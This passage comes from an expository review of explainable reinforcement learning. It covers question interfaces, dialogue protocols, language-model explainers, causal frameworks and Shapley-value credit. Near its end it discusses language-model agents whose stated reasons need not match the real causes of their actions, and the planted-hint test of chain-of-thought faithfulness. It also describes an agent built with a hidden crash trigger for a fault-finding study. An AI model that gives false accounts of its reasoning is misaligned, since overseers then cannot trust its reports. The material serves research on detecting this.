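With a menu, a visitor could choose "Why didn't you?" from one list and "take the short corridor" from another. These choices specify the kind of question and the foil, so the system doesn't have to interpret language. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) built such an interface for a bot that plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. The user pauses the game, scrolls back to the moment in question and ticks "Why did?" or "Why didn't?". For "Why didn't?", the user also picks one of Mario's ten actions.

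A "Why did?" question doesn't name an alternative action, so the system compares the bot's action with its second-best one, as judged by a two-second simulation. For "Why didn't?", it compares the bot's action with the user's and searches for a change in the situation that would make the bot choose the user's action. One answer was that jumping right would make no progress, but that the bot would do it if a nearby square contained a pipe. The system also gives as reasons the two features of the situation that appear most often when the bot takes the same action in states of similar value. A fact that is true almost everywhere could therefore be presented as a reason.

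Users can correct the bot by changing the action or goal in its explanation. The system then retrains the bot for similar situations in 5 to 30 seconds. Thirteen people who were not RL experts tried this on a level designed to make the bot fail in three places. Twelve got the bot to the end of the level, and eight made all the changes they wanted. Nine preferred to ask only "Why didn't?" questions, which makes sense for people who already have a better action in mind. Most said it was very important to find the exact frame where the bot started to go wrong, which the menu did not help them do.

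### The moves in a conversation

People often respond to an explanation with another question or an objection. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues studied this in 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot logs, Reddit question sessions and Supreme Court transcripts. They labelled the parts of each dialogue and turned the patterns into a protocol, a set of rules for which move can follow which.

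A dialogue usually starts with a question. The system can answer it or ask for clarification, such as which alternative (the foil) the person has in mind. After the explanation, the person can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or challenge it. A challenge starts an argument within the explanation, in which the system concedes or replies with a counter-argument. The explanation can then continue.

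To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play the board game Ticket to Ride on a computer. An assistant used the opponent's moves and eye movements to predict their train routes. In one dialogue, the assistant predicted a route through Atlanta to Houston, and the player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso. The assistant agreed, saying that the opponent was now looking at El Paso. This is a good way to concede because it cites evidence.

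Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, people made moves in parallel, such as starting an argument while a question was still open. The setup made a high number more likely, because a hidden person worded the assistant's replies and had instructions to follow the protocol, so only the players could break it.

The protocol also has no step for checking whether the person has understood. An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton includes an examination stage for this, but Madumal and colleagues didn't find one in their data and treat an acknowledgement as enough. People sometimes say "I see" when they haven't understood, so a robot that needs to be understood should probably ask a question to check.

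### Asking to see the behaviour

Some questions are easier to answer with video than with words. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users describe a situation and then shows them clips of the agent in it. In pilot studies, users first typed requests as free text, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too vague for a formal search. Users instead choose from drop-down menus how the clip starts, how it ends and what must stay the same or change in between.

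In their main example, the agent drives a car on a four-lane motorway. A user might ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4, with the agent no longer behind a car at some point. ASQ-IT translates this into a logical formula:

lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ ◇ (not behind) ∧ ◇□ lane 4

As in Boggess and colleagues' queries about teams, ◇ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The symbol □ means "from then on". The program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a recording frame by frame and signals when the formula becomes true. The program searches forwards to find where a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where it starts, which takes about 0.2 seconds. It needs only recordings and an expert's definitions of terms such as "behind", not access to the agent's network or rewards.

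People without training in logic can use the motorway menus, which allow 30,000 different queries. Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people online, excluded two who finished suspiciously fast, and asked the rest to match queries with clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the correct answer from four options. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the constraints. Participants rated the system's effectiveness as good and its efficiency as neutral.

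A second study tested whether the clips help people find a fault. Amitai and colleagues built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, and then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students looked for this trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips of important moments chosen by a program called HIGHLIGHTS.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
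|---|---|---|
| Had the exact trigger among their first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Revised their guesses after using the system | 6 | 1 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started ahead, but three of its members gave up the correct answer for a vaguer one. One complained that even 100 videos would not help "because I need to refute". With ASQ-IT, a person who suspected lane 2 could ask for clips of the same manoeuvre in other lanes. Being able to look for counterexamples is a plausible reason for ASQ-IT's advantage, though the groups are too small to establish how large that advantage is, and an experimenter sat with every participant.

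ASQ-IT only shows behaviour that matches the query, which can mislead users. One student asked for a difficult lane change, hoping to see the agent fail, and the experimenter had to explain that failed attempts would not appear. Likewise, a query for trips that start at the junction and end at the recipient's door would make the delivery robot look perfectly reliable. Users also have to work out from the clips why the agent acted as it did.

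### A language model with a decision path

With a text box, users can ask a question without learning a set format. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, which fits a decision tree to approximate the agent's policy. To explain an action, the system converts the tree's path for the current state into text and gives it to a language model with a description of the task. The model writes an explanation, and the user can then ask it any question.

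The test task was a simulated search of 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. Zhang and colleagues picked moments when both strategies would lead to the same action, and checked whether the explanation correctly identified which strategy the agent was following.

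| Information about the agent's behaviour | Agent that acts at once | Agent that explores first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% correct | 90% correct |
| Sample of its states and actions | 60% correct | 0% correct |
| None | 70% correct | 0% correct |

Each figure covers only 20 explanations, but the pattern is clear. Without the path, the language model defaulted to describing the agent as doing the sensible thing, so it was often right about the agent that acted at once and always wrong about the other. The path also reduced hallucinations (false facts or faulty reasoning), which appeared in at most 15% of explanations for any type of situation, compared with up to 60% when the model had no information about the agent's behaviour.

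In 1,106 comparisons, 40 participants preferred explanations based on the path to those based on sampled states, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the path-based ones. They didn't seem to notice hallucinations. About half of the explanations based on sampled states contained one, but these did no worse in the comparisons than the rest. A user's satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether this kind of answer is accurate.

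Another ten people could chat with the model after reading an explanation. They found this helpful when the agent explored first, which they hadn't expected, but not when it acted at once. A chat may not help people more than a good set of fixed questions. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), which is not specific to RL, compares the two in an experiment, and its preliminary results show no significant difference on any of three measures of performance.

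Chatting also encourages users to ask questions that the system can't answer. The language model can't run the policy, so if a user asks what the medic would have done if a victim had been next door, it can only extrapolate from one path through a surrogate model.

### Sending each question to a tool

TalkToAgent, the system by Kim and colleagues that splits a reward into its parts, can run the policy. A person types a question into a single text box, and five language-model agents operate the system's several explanation methods. The RL agent they explain, called the controller here, sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the water in two lower tanks at target levels while two upper tanks drain into them.

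| Language-model agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Coordinator | Reads the question, chooses a tool and fills in its settings |
| Coder | Writes any program the tool needs, such as an alternative controller |
| Evaluator | Checks whether that program does what the user asked |
| Debugger | Advises the coder when the program fails |
| Explainer | Describes the tool's charts in words |

There are three groups of tools. Feature-importance tools use SHAP values to show which readings influenced a pump. Expected-outcome tools show which rewards should arrive and when. Counterfactual tools simulate an alternative, which can be a fixed voltage, a general style such as "more conservative", or a different controller that follows simple rules. (Gyevnár and colleagues' AXIS, by comparison, lets the language model choose a series of experiments.)

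Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions to test the coordinator. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation 97.5% of the time when its instructions included examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could handle. These are good results, but people unfamiliar with the tools would probably phrase their questions in ways that are harder to match to a tool.

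Writing alternative controllers was harder. The coder had up to ten attempts at each of ten requests, and the researchers repeated the test seven times. Without the debugger, the coder often got stuck on the same error, such as combining lists of different lengths. The debugger considerably reduced the number of attempts and failures. The evaluator also caught programs that ran without errors but did the wrong thing. In one case, the user had asked for a pump to run at full power whenever a tank was low, and the program did this only some of the time.

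### One question, four places to go wrong

One of Kim and colleagues' examples shows how an error can enter at each stage. When the target levels change, the water level in tank 1 at first moves the wrong way, because each pump affects several tanks. A user asks why the controller doesn't do the opposite between 4,000 and 4,200 seconds, to limit this effect.

The coordinator first has to interpret "opposite". TalkToAgent takes each pump's voltage at the start of the period and reverses every later change from it:

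new voltage = starting voltage + α × (original voltage − starting voltage)

Here α is negative. If α is −1 and the controller would have raised a pump from 4 to 6 volts, the simulation lowers it to 2. This interpretation is reasonable, but a user might have meant swapping the two pumps' voltages. GPT-4.1 filled in the settings correctly in every test, where "correctly" means only that they fit the system's own definition of the word.

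The coordinator also has to choose the right tool. If it chose feature importance, the user would learn that the error in tank 2's level had the most influence on pump 1, but not what was wrong with doing the opposite.

The tool itself may be faulty. Kim and colleagues found and corrected an error in their SHAP program, so the feature-importance answer in their supplement differs slightly from the one in the main paper. They report that this did not affect their conclusions. Testing the coordinator could not have revealed the error, because it sent the question to the right tool with the right settings.

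Finally, the explainer has to describe the result. According to the paper's main text, opposite control immediately reduced the wrong-way movement in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2. According to the sample answer in the supplement, it amplified the movement and destabilised both tanks. Control got worse overall in both accounts, but they differ on whether the wrong-way movement was reduced, which was what the user wanted. Kim and colleagues note that the tools' results are reproducible while the language model's wording varies, so the contradiction probably arose in the wording.

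TalkToAgent shows its charts with the text, so an expert may notice if the text describes them badly. It would also help if the system showed how it had interpreted the question, as MYCIN did, by stating before the answer which tool it chose, which period it used and what it took "opposite" to mean. The user could then correct a misreading without knowing anything about the controller.

### An answer that can be tested

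In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use the language model only to translate a question, such as "When will you tilt the antenna up?", into a query for a database of the agent's recorded states and actions. Ordinary programs do the rest. The researchers also tried three language models for writing the answers, but used a template instead because the models left out some of the information.

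Terra and colleagues' method updates Hayes and Shah's, which gives no useful answer if an action occurs under every combination of conditions, as happened in two of the four test problems. The updated method divides each feature into levels such as low, medium and high, and groups similar cases. It then sets aside the rarer cases in each group and reports the levels that the rest share. For the delivery robot, the answer might be "I take the long corridor when reflectance is high and battery is above low."

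The program then turns these sentences into rules that can control the environment in the agent's place. Each condition is weighted by the proportion of matching cases in which the agent took the action. In a new state, the rules select the action with the highest total weight, or use the nearest condition if none fits. The rules can be tested on how often they select the same action as the agent and how well they perform the task without it.

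In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, rules that divided each feature into five levels matched 91.6% of the agent's actions and completed the task in some runs. Adjusting the boundaries between levels raised the match to 93.7%. The rules did badly in CartPole and LunarLander, where a few wrong actions at critical moments can ruin a run. The fourth problem was a simulated phone network, in which agents tilt antennas to improve coverage and signal quality.

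| What controls the antennas | Actions matching the agent's | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 0.554 |
| Rules from Hayes and Shah's method | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| New rules, two levels | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| New rules, six levels | 80.2% | 0.505 |

The rules that matched the agent best earned the least reward, and those that matched it worst came closest to its performance. The runs were short, so the differences in reward may not mean much. Still, rules can evidently perform well without describing how this agent works, so an engineer who wants an explanation should judge them by how closely they match the agent, not by how much reward they earn.

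Neither test covers the language model's part. Terra and colleagues do not report how often it produces the right query, and they build the rules directly from the recorded actions. If the model translated "wet" as a reflectance above 0.5 instead of 0.7, the answer would accurately summarize the wrong cases. An engineer could spot this error by reading the query, but a visitor probably couldn't. The answers are also hard to read. The six-level rules for the antennas contain 20 conditions, and a single condition can mention five features.

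### Questions that assume something false

A visitor might ask "Why did you take the short corridor?" when the robot took the long one. A menu can prevent such questions by listing only what happened, and a system with a log can check the claim against it. When visitors type their own questions, a language model may accept the claim and explain a trip that never took place. TalkToAgent's coordinator has instructions to return an error for requests its tools can't handle, but a question can fit a tool and still contain a false claim. All 90 of Kim and colleagues' test questions belonged to a supported type, so the routing score doesn't show how the system handles unsupported requests or false claims.

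Some tools test the assumption behind a question as they answer it. The user who asked about opposite control assumed that it would limit the wrong-way movement in tank 1, and the simulation showed what it would do. Boggess and colleagues' system for robot teams checks whether the robots ever follow the questioner's plan before it explains why they don't.

A language model given only a decision path has less information to draw on. In an earlier version of their work, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) include a chat in which a user asks why the medic did not consider the victim in a certain room. The path doesn't mention a victim there. The model answers that if there is one, either the medic's observation missed the victim or the medic ignored it, which could be a flaw in its decision-making. This answer leaves out the possibility that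 the medic did consider the victim but the surrogate tree omitted this. The system could also have looked up whether the room contained a victim.

Correcting the questioner is risky because the person may be right. If a staff member asks, "Why did you go the long way when the short corridor was dry?", the robot should give its sensor reading instead of just saying that the floor was wet, so that the person can tell which of them is mistaken.

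Assumptions about motives are the hardest to catch. If a visitor asked "Why do you avoid water?", a robot that actually responds to the yellow sign would still answer confidently. A search for matching cases, by database query or video clip, would seem to confirm the assumption. The visitor has no reason to ask about the rare trips when the sign was missing, which could reveal the mistake.

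## Can the existing methods be united in one framework?

TalkToAgent can send a question to any of several tools, but it has no information about how their answers fit together. Someone who asks why a parcel is late may need to know what the robot detected, what it was trying to achieve and what got in its way. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz tried to put all such answers in one causal diagram with the Causal XRL Framework (CXF), which they proposed in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They adapted the diagram from psychological research on how people explain each other's behaviour.

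### How people explain people

Böhm and Pfister (2015) argue in *How people explain their own and others' behavior* that the kind of behaviour determines which causes come to mind. People may explain a tennis player's victory by hard practice, but they explain sadness by an event that caused it, because people don't try to be sad.

The model has seven categories, which serve both as things to explain and as explanations: goals, lasting dispositions (such as traits and skills), temporary states (such as emotions), actions, outcomes, uncontrollable events, and attributes of whatever the behaviour is directed at. Thirteen rules link them. If John fails an exam, for instance, five kinds of cause can explain that outcome: he didn't study (an action), he was nervous (a temporary state), he is dull (a disposition), the exam was too hard (an attribute of the exam), or he had bad luck (an uncontrollable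 event). A goal can in turn explain his action, and a higher goal or a temporary state can explain that goal.

Böhm and Pfister tested the rules in two experiments. When people explained behaviour in their own words, they followed the rules. They also produced explanations that fitted the rules faster and more often than ones that didn't. This is evidence about which answers come naturally to people, but the model doesn't imply that those answers are correct.

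### Seven nodes for an agent

Dazeley and colleagues keep the seven categories but rename three of them. "Temporary state" becomes "disposition" because "state" already has a meaning in RL. "Disposition" therefore means something lasting in the original network but something temporary in the CXF.

| Node in the CXF | Böhm and Pfister's category | Meaning for an RL agent | Level of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
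| Perception | Stimulus attribute | The state the agent receives and anything it infers from it | Reaction |
| Action | Action | What the agent does | Reaction |
| Outcome | Outcome | The resulting change in the environment or the agent | Reaction |
| Goal | Goal | The goal or objective it is pursuing now | Disposition |
| Disposition | Temporary state | A passing internal condition, such as a changed parameter or a crossed safety threshold | Disposition |
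| Event | Event | Something the agent didn't intend or control, such as a wheel slipping or another agent's move | Social |
| Expectation | Disposition | What the people around the agent expect of it | Cultural |

The diagram is meant to allow the same causal paths as the original. With the names changed, the thirteen rules are:

| To explain | Cite |
|---|---|
| An action | A goal |
| A goal | A higher goal or a disposition |
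| A disposition | An expectation, a perception or an event |
| An outcome | An action, a disposition, an expectation, a perception or an event |
| An event | An expectation or an earlier event |

A late parcel can involve all seven nodes. The staff expect robots to put safety before speed when floors are slippery (expectation). The delivery robot's floor sensor detects water in the short corridor (perception), so the robot starts to give more weight to avoiding falls (disposition). It now aims to arrive without falling instead of as fast as possible (goal) and takes the long corridor (action). Halfway along, a cleaner's trolley blocks its way for three minutes (event). The parcel arrives late but undamaged (outcome).

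The robot doesn't have to give this whole explanation. Dazeley and colleagues note that a person with a scratched hand can just say they tripped and let the listener infer the rest. The robot could likewise say "A trolley blocked my way" or "I went the long way to avoid falling." But the CXF has arrows and no equations, so it can't determine which short answer is better. If the detour added four minutes and the trolley three, a simulation without the trolley would show that blaming only the trolley leaves out the larger cause.

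The disposition in this example can be an actual number inside the robot. Multi-objective RL trains an agent to keep a separate Q-value for each objective, much as reward decomposition does, and the agent can then change how it weighs them. In the earlier figures for the junction, the long corridor was worth 7.5 for delivery and −0.5 for falls, and the short one 9.0 and −3.0. Leaving out the smaller rewards, the robot could score each corridor as

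score = delivery + w × falls

where w is the weight on falls. With w at 0.5, the short corridor wins by 7.5 to 7.25. With w at 1, the long one wins by 7.0 to 6.0. The choice changes when w passes 0.6. If detecting water raises w from 0.5 to 1, "I became more cautious because the floor was wet" is a true account of the decision.

Renaming the nodes also causes a problem. In the original network, a disposition, or lasting trait, can explain an event, as when a clumsy person trips. In the corresponding CXF rule, an expectation explains an event, but a wheel doesn't slip because of what the staff expect. The new name also leaves no obvious place for a robot's lasting abilities and defects, such as worn tyres.

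### From reaction to culture

The levels in the table come from an earlier paper by the same researchers, who adapted them from work on animal minds. They rank explanations by how much intention they attribute to the agent. A *reaction*, or zero-order explanation, describes how an input led to an output and attributes no intention. A first-order explanation gives the agent's goal and the internal condition behind it. A second-order, or *social*, explanation takes account of what others in the environment are doing or intend to do. An Nth-order, or *cultural*, explanation describes how the agent changed its behaviour to suit what it believes others expect. Meta-explanation, which describes how the system produced the explanation, is outside this ranking.

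An explanation's level in the CXF does not depend on its length or detail, so a long and precise account of the floor sensor would still be a reaction. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) also uses the phrase "levels of explanation", but its four levels combine high or low verbosity with the presence or absence of a justification.

Most XRL research in 2021 offered only reactions, so Dazeley and colleagues also drew a simplified CXF to describe it. This version contains perception, action and outcome. A dotted arrow from perception to action replaces everything between them in the full diagram. The simplified version suits a standard RL agent, which has one preset goal. Such an agent can't explain why it chose its goal because it had no choice, but its designers can tell users what the goal is. The original delivery robot fits this version because its reward always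 gave falls the same weight.

### Why didn't you catch the ball?

Giving people all seven parts of an answer at once would overload them, so Dazeley and colleagues combine the CXF with a model of conversation in which the system presents one level at a time.

The system first interprets the question and then checks the question's assumptions. "Why didn't you catch the ball?" assumes that the agent knew there was a ball and failed to catch it. If the agent never detected a ball, explaining its goals would be irrelevant, so the system turns directly to perception and answers that it saw no ball. If the agent did catch the ball, the system tells the user so.

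If the assumptions hold, the system first answers at the highest level available, which is the most general. For a robot playing with children, this might be "People expect me not to lunge when children are close." Each time the user asks again or looks dissatisfied, the system moves down a level. It might mention the child who ran across, then the robot's goal of staying upright, and finally the moment it detected the ball. The conversation ends when the user is satisfied, changes the subject or has heard every explanation.

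Checking assumptions is a strength of this model, because a language model may simply accept a question that rests on a false one. The rule for stopping is weaker, because a user may be satisfied with a wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, people who read language models' explanations didn't seem to notice the hallucinations. Starting at the top makes this mistake more likely, since a general remark about safety is easy to accept and hard to check. An engineer looking for a fault would do better to start with perception.

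### Which nodes have filled up since 2021

In 2021 Dazeley and colleagues wrote that nobody in XRL had tried to build a system like the CXF, although a few researchers had combined perception with action. They considered the most advanced system outside RL to be that of Neerincx and colleagues, which gives both perceptual and cognitive explanations. TalkToAgent now combines more methods for an RL agent, but all of these methods concern perception, action and outcome.

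Most later work also addresses these three nodes. Counterfactual states show which perceptions would change an action, and rollouts show what outcome another action would have had.

Methods for explaining an agent's goals have also progressed. Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy selects a sub-task and a low-level policy carries it out. Twelve of them focus on making the policies interpretable. One, by Rietz and colleagues (2023), adds reward decomposition to explain single actions as well as the policy. A sub-task is a good basis for explaining a goal because the high-level policy selected it, whereas the intentions that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues read from policy graphs come from an observer's list of possible desires.

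Events have a partial solution. To explain that an event caused a delay, Dazeley and colleagues want the agent to predict what would have happened without it and compare that with what did happen. AXIS does something close to this when it removes a vehicle from a simulated scene, though the cars in its tests used planning algorithms instead of RL. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses a structural causal model with a place for both kinds of event:

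Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

The new state Sₜ depends on the previous state, the actions Aₜ₋₁ of all the agents, and a noise variable Uₜ for chance. If the cleaner counts as an agent, leaving the trolley in the corridor is one of the actions in Aₜ₋₁, while a slipping wheel is part of Uₜ. An explanation can change either the actions or the noise and hold the other fixed. The noise is hard to recover because nobody observes it.

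Changes of disposition seem to have attracted much less attention, although RL agents capable of them already existed in 2021. Dazeley and colleagues describe Q-steering, an algorithm in which an agent's pull towards a neglected objective can grow until the agent switches to it. They also mention an agent by Barros and colleagues that turned its estimated chances of success into a "mood" while playing competitive games. Neither system explained how the internal change had altered the agent's goal.

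The expectations category remains almost empty. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) shows what an answer in this category could look like. Its agent schedules hospital nurses under 20 written rules, 18 of which record the nurses' own preferences, and is penalized for breaking one. Leaving a shift short of staff adds 5 penalty points plus one for each missing nurse, so putting one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds 7. Ignoring a preference adds 3.

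When someone asks about an assignment, the program constructs a schedule without it and looks for new penalties. The answer is that the agent made the assignment to prevent an undesirable event, such as an understaffed night. This explains the agent's behaviour by what others expect, and those expectations do affect its choices. However, the agent is a logic program whose rules were written by people. An RL agent could receive similar penalties as separate parts of its reward, as the delivery robot already does for jostling people. It would then learn to avoid the penalties without representing what people expect, so it couldn't notice that visitors to a children's ward expect more care than warehouse staff do. Dazeley and colleagues have adjusting to such differences in mind when they describe agents that model the expectations placed on them.

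So the conversation model would start with the nodes for which RL offers the least. A developer who followed it today would have to omit the top levels or let a language model invent them.

### Sorting the papers

A more modest way to unify the field is to classify its methods. Saulières reports that researchers have not agreed on how to classify them, and the existing schemes group the methods by different criteria.

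Milani and colleagues sort 49 representative papers by the part of the agent they explain. *Feature importance* covers the immediate context of an action, *learning process and MDP* covers past experience and parts of the decision problem such as the reward, and *policy level* covers long-term behaviour. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, propose what they call a unified taxonomy. It classifies methods mainly by how many time steps affect the current decision, and which actions in those steps do. It also records whether the environment and the policy involve chance, and whether there is one agent or several. Saulières classifies methods first by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and then by how they explain it.

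Different papers can classify the same work quite differently. In 2019 Beyret and colleagues described a hierarchical agent whose upper level sets sub-goals for the lower one. Milani and colleagues group it with methods that decompose the reward, while Saulières groups it with policies that are readable by design. Dazeley and colleagues discuss it under explanations of actions and suggest extending it to goals. All three choices are reasonable, since the agent has sub-goals, a Q-value for each sub-task and a readable structure.

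Saulières's scheme is probably the most convenient for choosing a method. Someone who wants to know when the robot takes the long corridor can look under policies, and someone who wants to know about this morning's detour can look under single actions. But a taxonomy only lists a method for explaining goals beside one for explaining perceptions, without connecting their answers. The CXF's arrows provide a rule for using the perception to explain the goal.

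Comparing the schemes also reveals a gap in the CXF, which is that none of its seven nodes represents training. Milani and colleagues' learning category includes methods that find the training experiences behind a decision. One, by Gottesman and colleagues (2020), looks for experiences whose removal would greatly change the estimated Q-values. If the delivery robot avoids the short corridor because it fell there before the owners replaced the floor, those old falls are the most useful thing an engineer could learn about.

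### One set of axioms

Nashed and colleagues offer a stricter, mathematical kind of unity. They represent a whole Markov decision process as one structural causal model, so that a system can use the same method to answer causal questions about its different components. They left it to later studies to test whether users prefer these explanations to those from simpler rules of thumb.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) starts from the game theory problem of how to divide the credit for a joint result. In a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two parties have the majority needed to pass a vote, but no party has it alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always creates the majority. Each party comes second in a third of the possible orders, so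 each receives a third of the credit, however many seats it has. A party's average contribution over all orders is its Shapley value.

In Beechey and colleagues' theory, the features of the agent's state take the place of the parties. The theory requires the credits to satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none.
- **Linearity:** if an agent mixes two policies, the credits mix in the same proportions.
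- **Symmetry:** features that always contribute equally receive equal credit.
- **Nullity:** a feature that never contributes anything receives no credit.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing the credit satisfies all four. For two features, the credit of feature i is

φᵢ = ½ [ v(i) − v(none) + v(both) − v(other) ]

where v is the result when the agent knows only the features in brackets. Changing what v measures gives three kinds of explanation. For *behaviour*, v is the probability of an action. For *outcomes*, it is the total reward the agent can expect if it acts on those features alone in this state and on full information everywhere else. For *predictions*, it is an estimate of that reward by someone who knows only those features.

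The main example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance as 10 miles. The sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for arriving, so it can expect 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second.

| What the credits explain | First junction: direction, distance | Second junction: direction, distance |
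|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the probability of the turn it takes | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcome: the reward it can expect | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction: an estimate of that reward | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign changes the car's behaviour but not the outcome, because the left and right routes are equally long. At the second junction, a wrong turn leads off the map. A car that guessed there would score only 4 points on average, so the sign is worth 5 points, shared between its two features. The prediction credits are negative at the first junction because seeing a sign far from the destination lowers the estimate below its average of 8.5.

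Earlier researchers often confused these questions. Several applied Shapley values to an agent's value estimates, which explains the agent's predictions but could easily be mistaken for an explanation of its behaviour. Beechey and colleagues show the difference with noughts and crosses. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so no square helps predict the result and every square gets zero credit for the prediction. But when the opponent is about to complete a line, its two marks get the most credit for the outcome, because the player has to see them to block the line.

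In the CXF's terms, behaviour is the link from perception to action, and outcome is the link from perception to outcome. The theory therefore assigns exact numbers to links in the simplified diagram but leaves out goals, dispositions and expectations.

The numbers also depend on how the agent is assumed to act when it doesn't know a feature. Beechey and colleagues average over the situations the agent actually meets that match the known features. Suppose the delivery robot responds only to the yellow sign and that, as in the corridor log, the sign and water are both present on 90 of 200 visits, both absent on 90, and each present alone on 10. The robot takes the long corridor on half of all visits and on 90% of visits when the floor is wet. On a visit with both, the sign receives ½ (1 − 0.5 + 1 − 0.9) = 0.3. The water receives ½ (0.9 − 0.5 + 1 − 1) = 0.2, which is two-fifths of the credit,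 even though it had no effect on the decision.

Another version fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones. Here it correctly gives the sign the full 0.5 and the water nothing. Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid this version because it can create impossible states, where the policy's response is meaningless, and because neural networks rarely ignore a feature completely. Both objections are fair, but the sign and water can occur in any combination, so an engineer who wants to know what this robot responds to should use the independent version.

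Exact calculation is possible only for small problems, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. A 16-square Minesweeper board, with about 175,000 possible states, was near the limit. The results are also easy to misread. Beechey and colleagues warn that the credits do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. They also admit that in a 2023 paper they accidentally swapped the credits for a taxi's two coordinates and still found an interpretation for the swapped values.

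### Does the diagram have to match the agent?

A more basic objection to the CXF is that its diagram describes how people explain human behaviour, and an RL agent need not decide in that way. People may not decide that way either. Böhm and Pfister write that folk theories like these "might be completely wrong" as scientific theories of behaviour. Dazeley and colleagues themselves accept that an RL agent without a model of its environment essentially learns "a habit, rather than a goal".

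*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* describes a model that makes the mismatch clearer. In this model, people call behaviour intentional only if they see five things: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action leads to it, an intention to act, the skill to do so, and awareness of fulfilling the intention while acting. A robot that picks the larger of two Q-values may have the skill, but its supposed belief that the long corridor prevents falls is at most one factor in a Q-value.

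A defender of the CXF can reply that the diagram organises answers for people, whatever happens inside the agent. Miller makes a similar point in favour of treating explanation as a conversation, which does not tie a designer to a particular model of how decisions are made or causes are found. Böhm and Pfister's experiments also support this reply, because answers in a familiar form should be easier to follow.

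The reply justifies using the diagram to interpret questions and to decide what to say first, but not filling every node. A listener who hears "I was being cautious" will expect the robot to be less cautious at other times and may try to hurry it. That answer is sound if the robot has a weight w that rises when the floor is wet, because an engineer can set w back to 0.5 and watch the robot take the short corridor. If the robot's designers fixed the penalty for falls before training, the system should leave the disposition out and say that the robot always weighs falls the same way.

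## Can an agent that uses language explain itself?

Many of today's most capable agents are language models trained partly by RL, so a user can ask one why it did something. A language model can supply a sentence for every node of Dazeley and colleagues' diagram, including nodes that correspond to nothing in its network.

Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. It receives a description of the junction that mentions a wet floor and a yellow sign, and outputs "take the long corridor". When a visitor asks why, it outputs "because the short corridor is wet". This reply is a new output computed from the conversation so far, and it need not depend on whatever produced the choice. RL may have rewarded the model for quick deliveries and for replies that people liked. Neither reward depends on whether the water or the sign caused the detour, so a false explanation can receive as much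 reward as a true one.

### Rationales learned from human players

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to explain its moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road. They wanted the explanations to sound as if a human had made the moves.

The training data therefore came from people. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), the game paused for ten seconds after each action while the player explained it aloud, and speech recognition transcribed the explanation. A neural network of the kind used for translation at the time learned to produce a similar sentence from a game position and an action. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports that the network received the same 7 × 7 window of the game as the agent. The researchers scored its sentences with BLEU, a machine translation measure that compares a text's wording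 with a reference text's.

A high score therefore meant that a rationale resembled the reference wording, not that it gave the agent's reason. If one frog had learned to watch the cars and another had learned to jump at fixed intervals, the network would give both the same rationale whenever they made the same jump in the same position. *Automated Rationale Generation* acknowledges that its rationales may not reveal how the agent decides. People still found such rationales more satisfying than the alternatives that Ehsan and colleagues tested.

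Language models also learn from human writing, so they can produce the reason a person would probably have given. But a language model acts and explains with the same network, whereas the Frogger agent used a separate one for its explanations. A language model's explanations could therefore, in principle, draw on the real causes of its actions.

### Planting a hint

To check a model's stated reason for an answer, researchers need to know the actual cause, and one way is to introduce the cause themselves. They give the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. They then check whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions the hint's influence.

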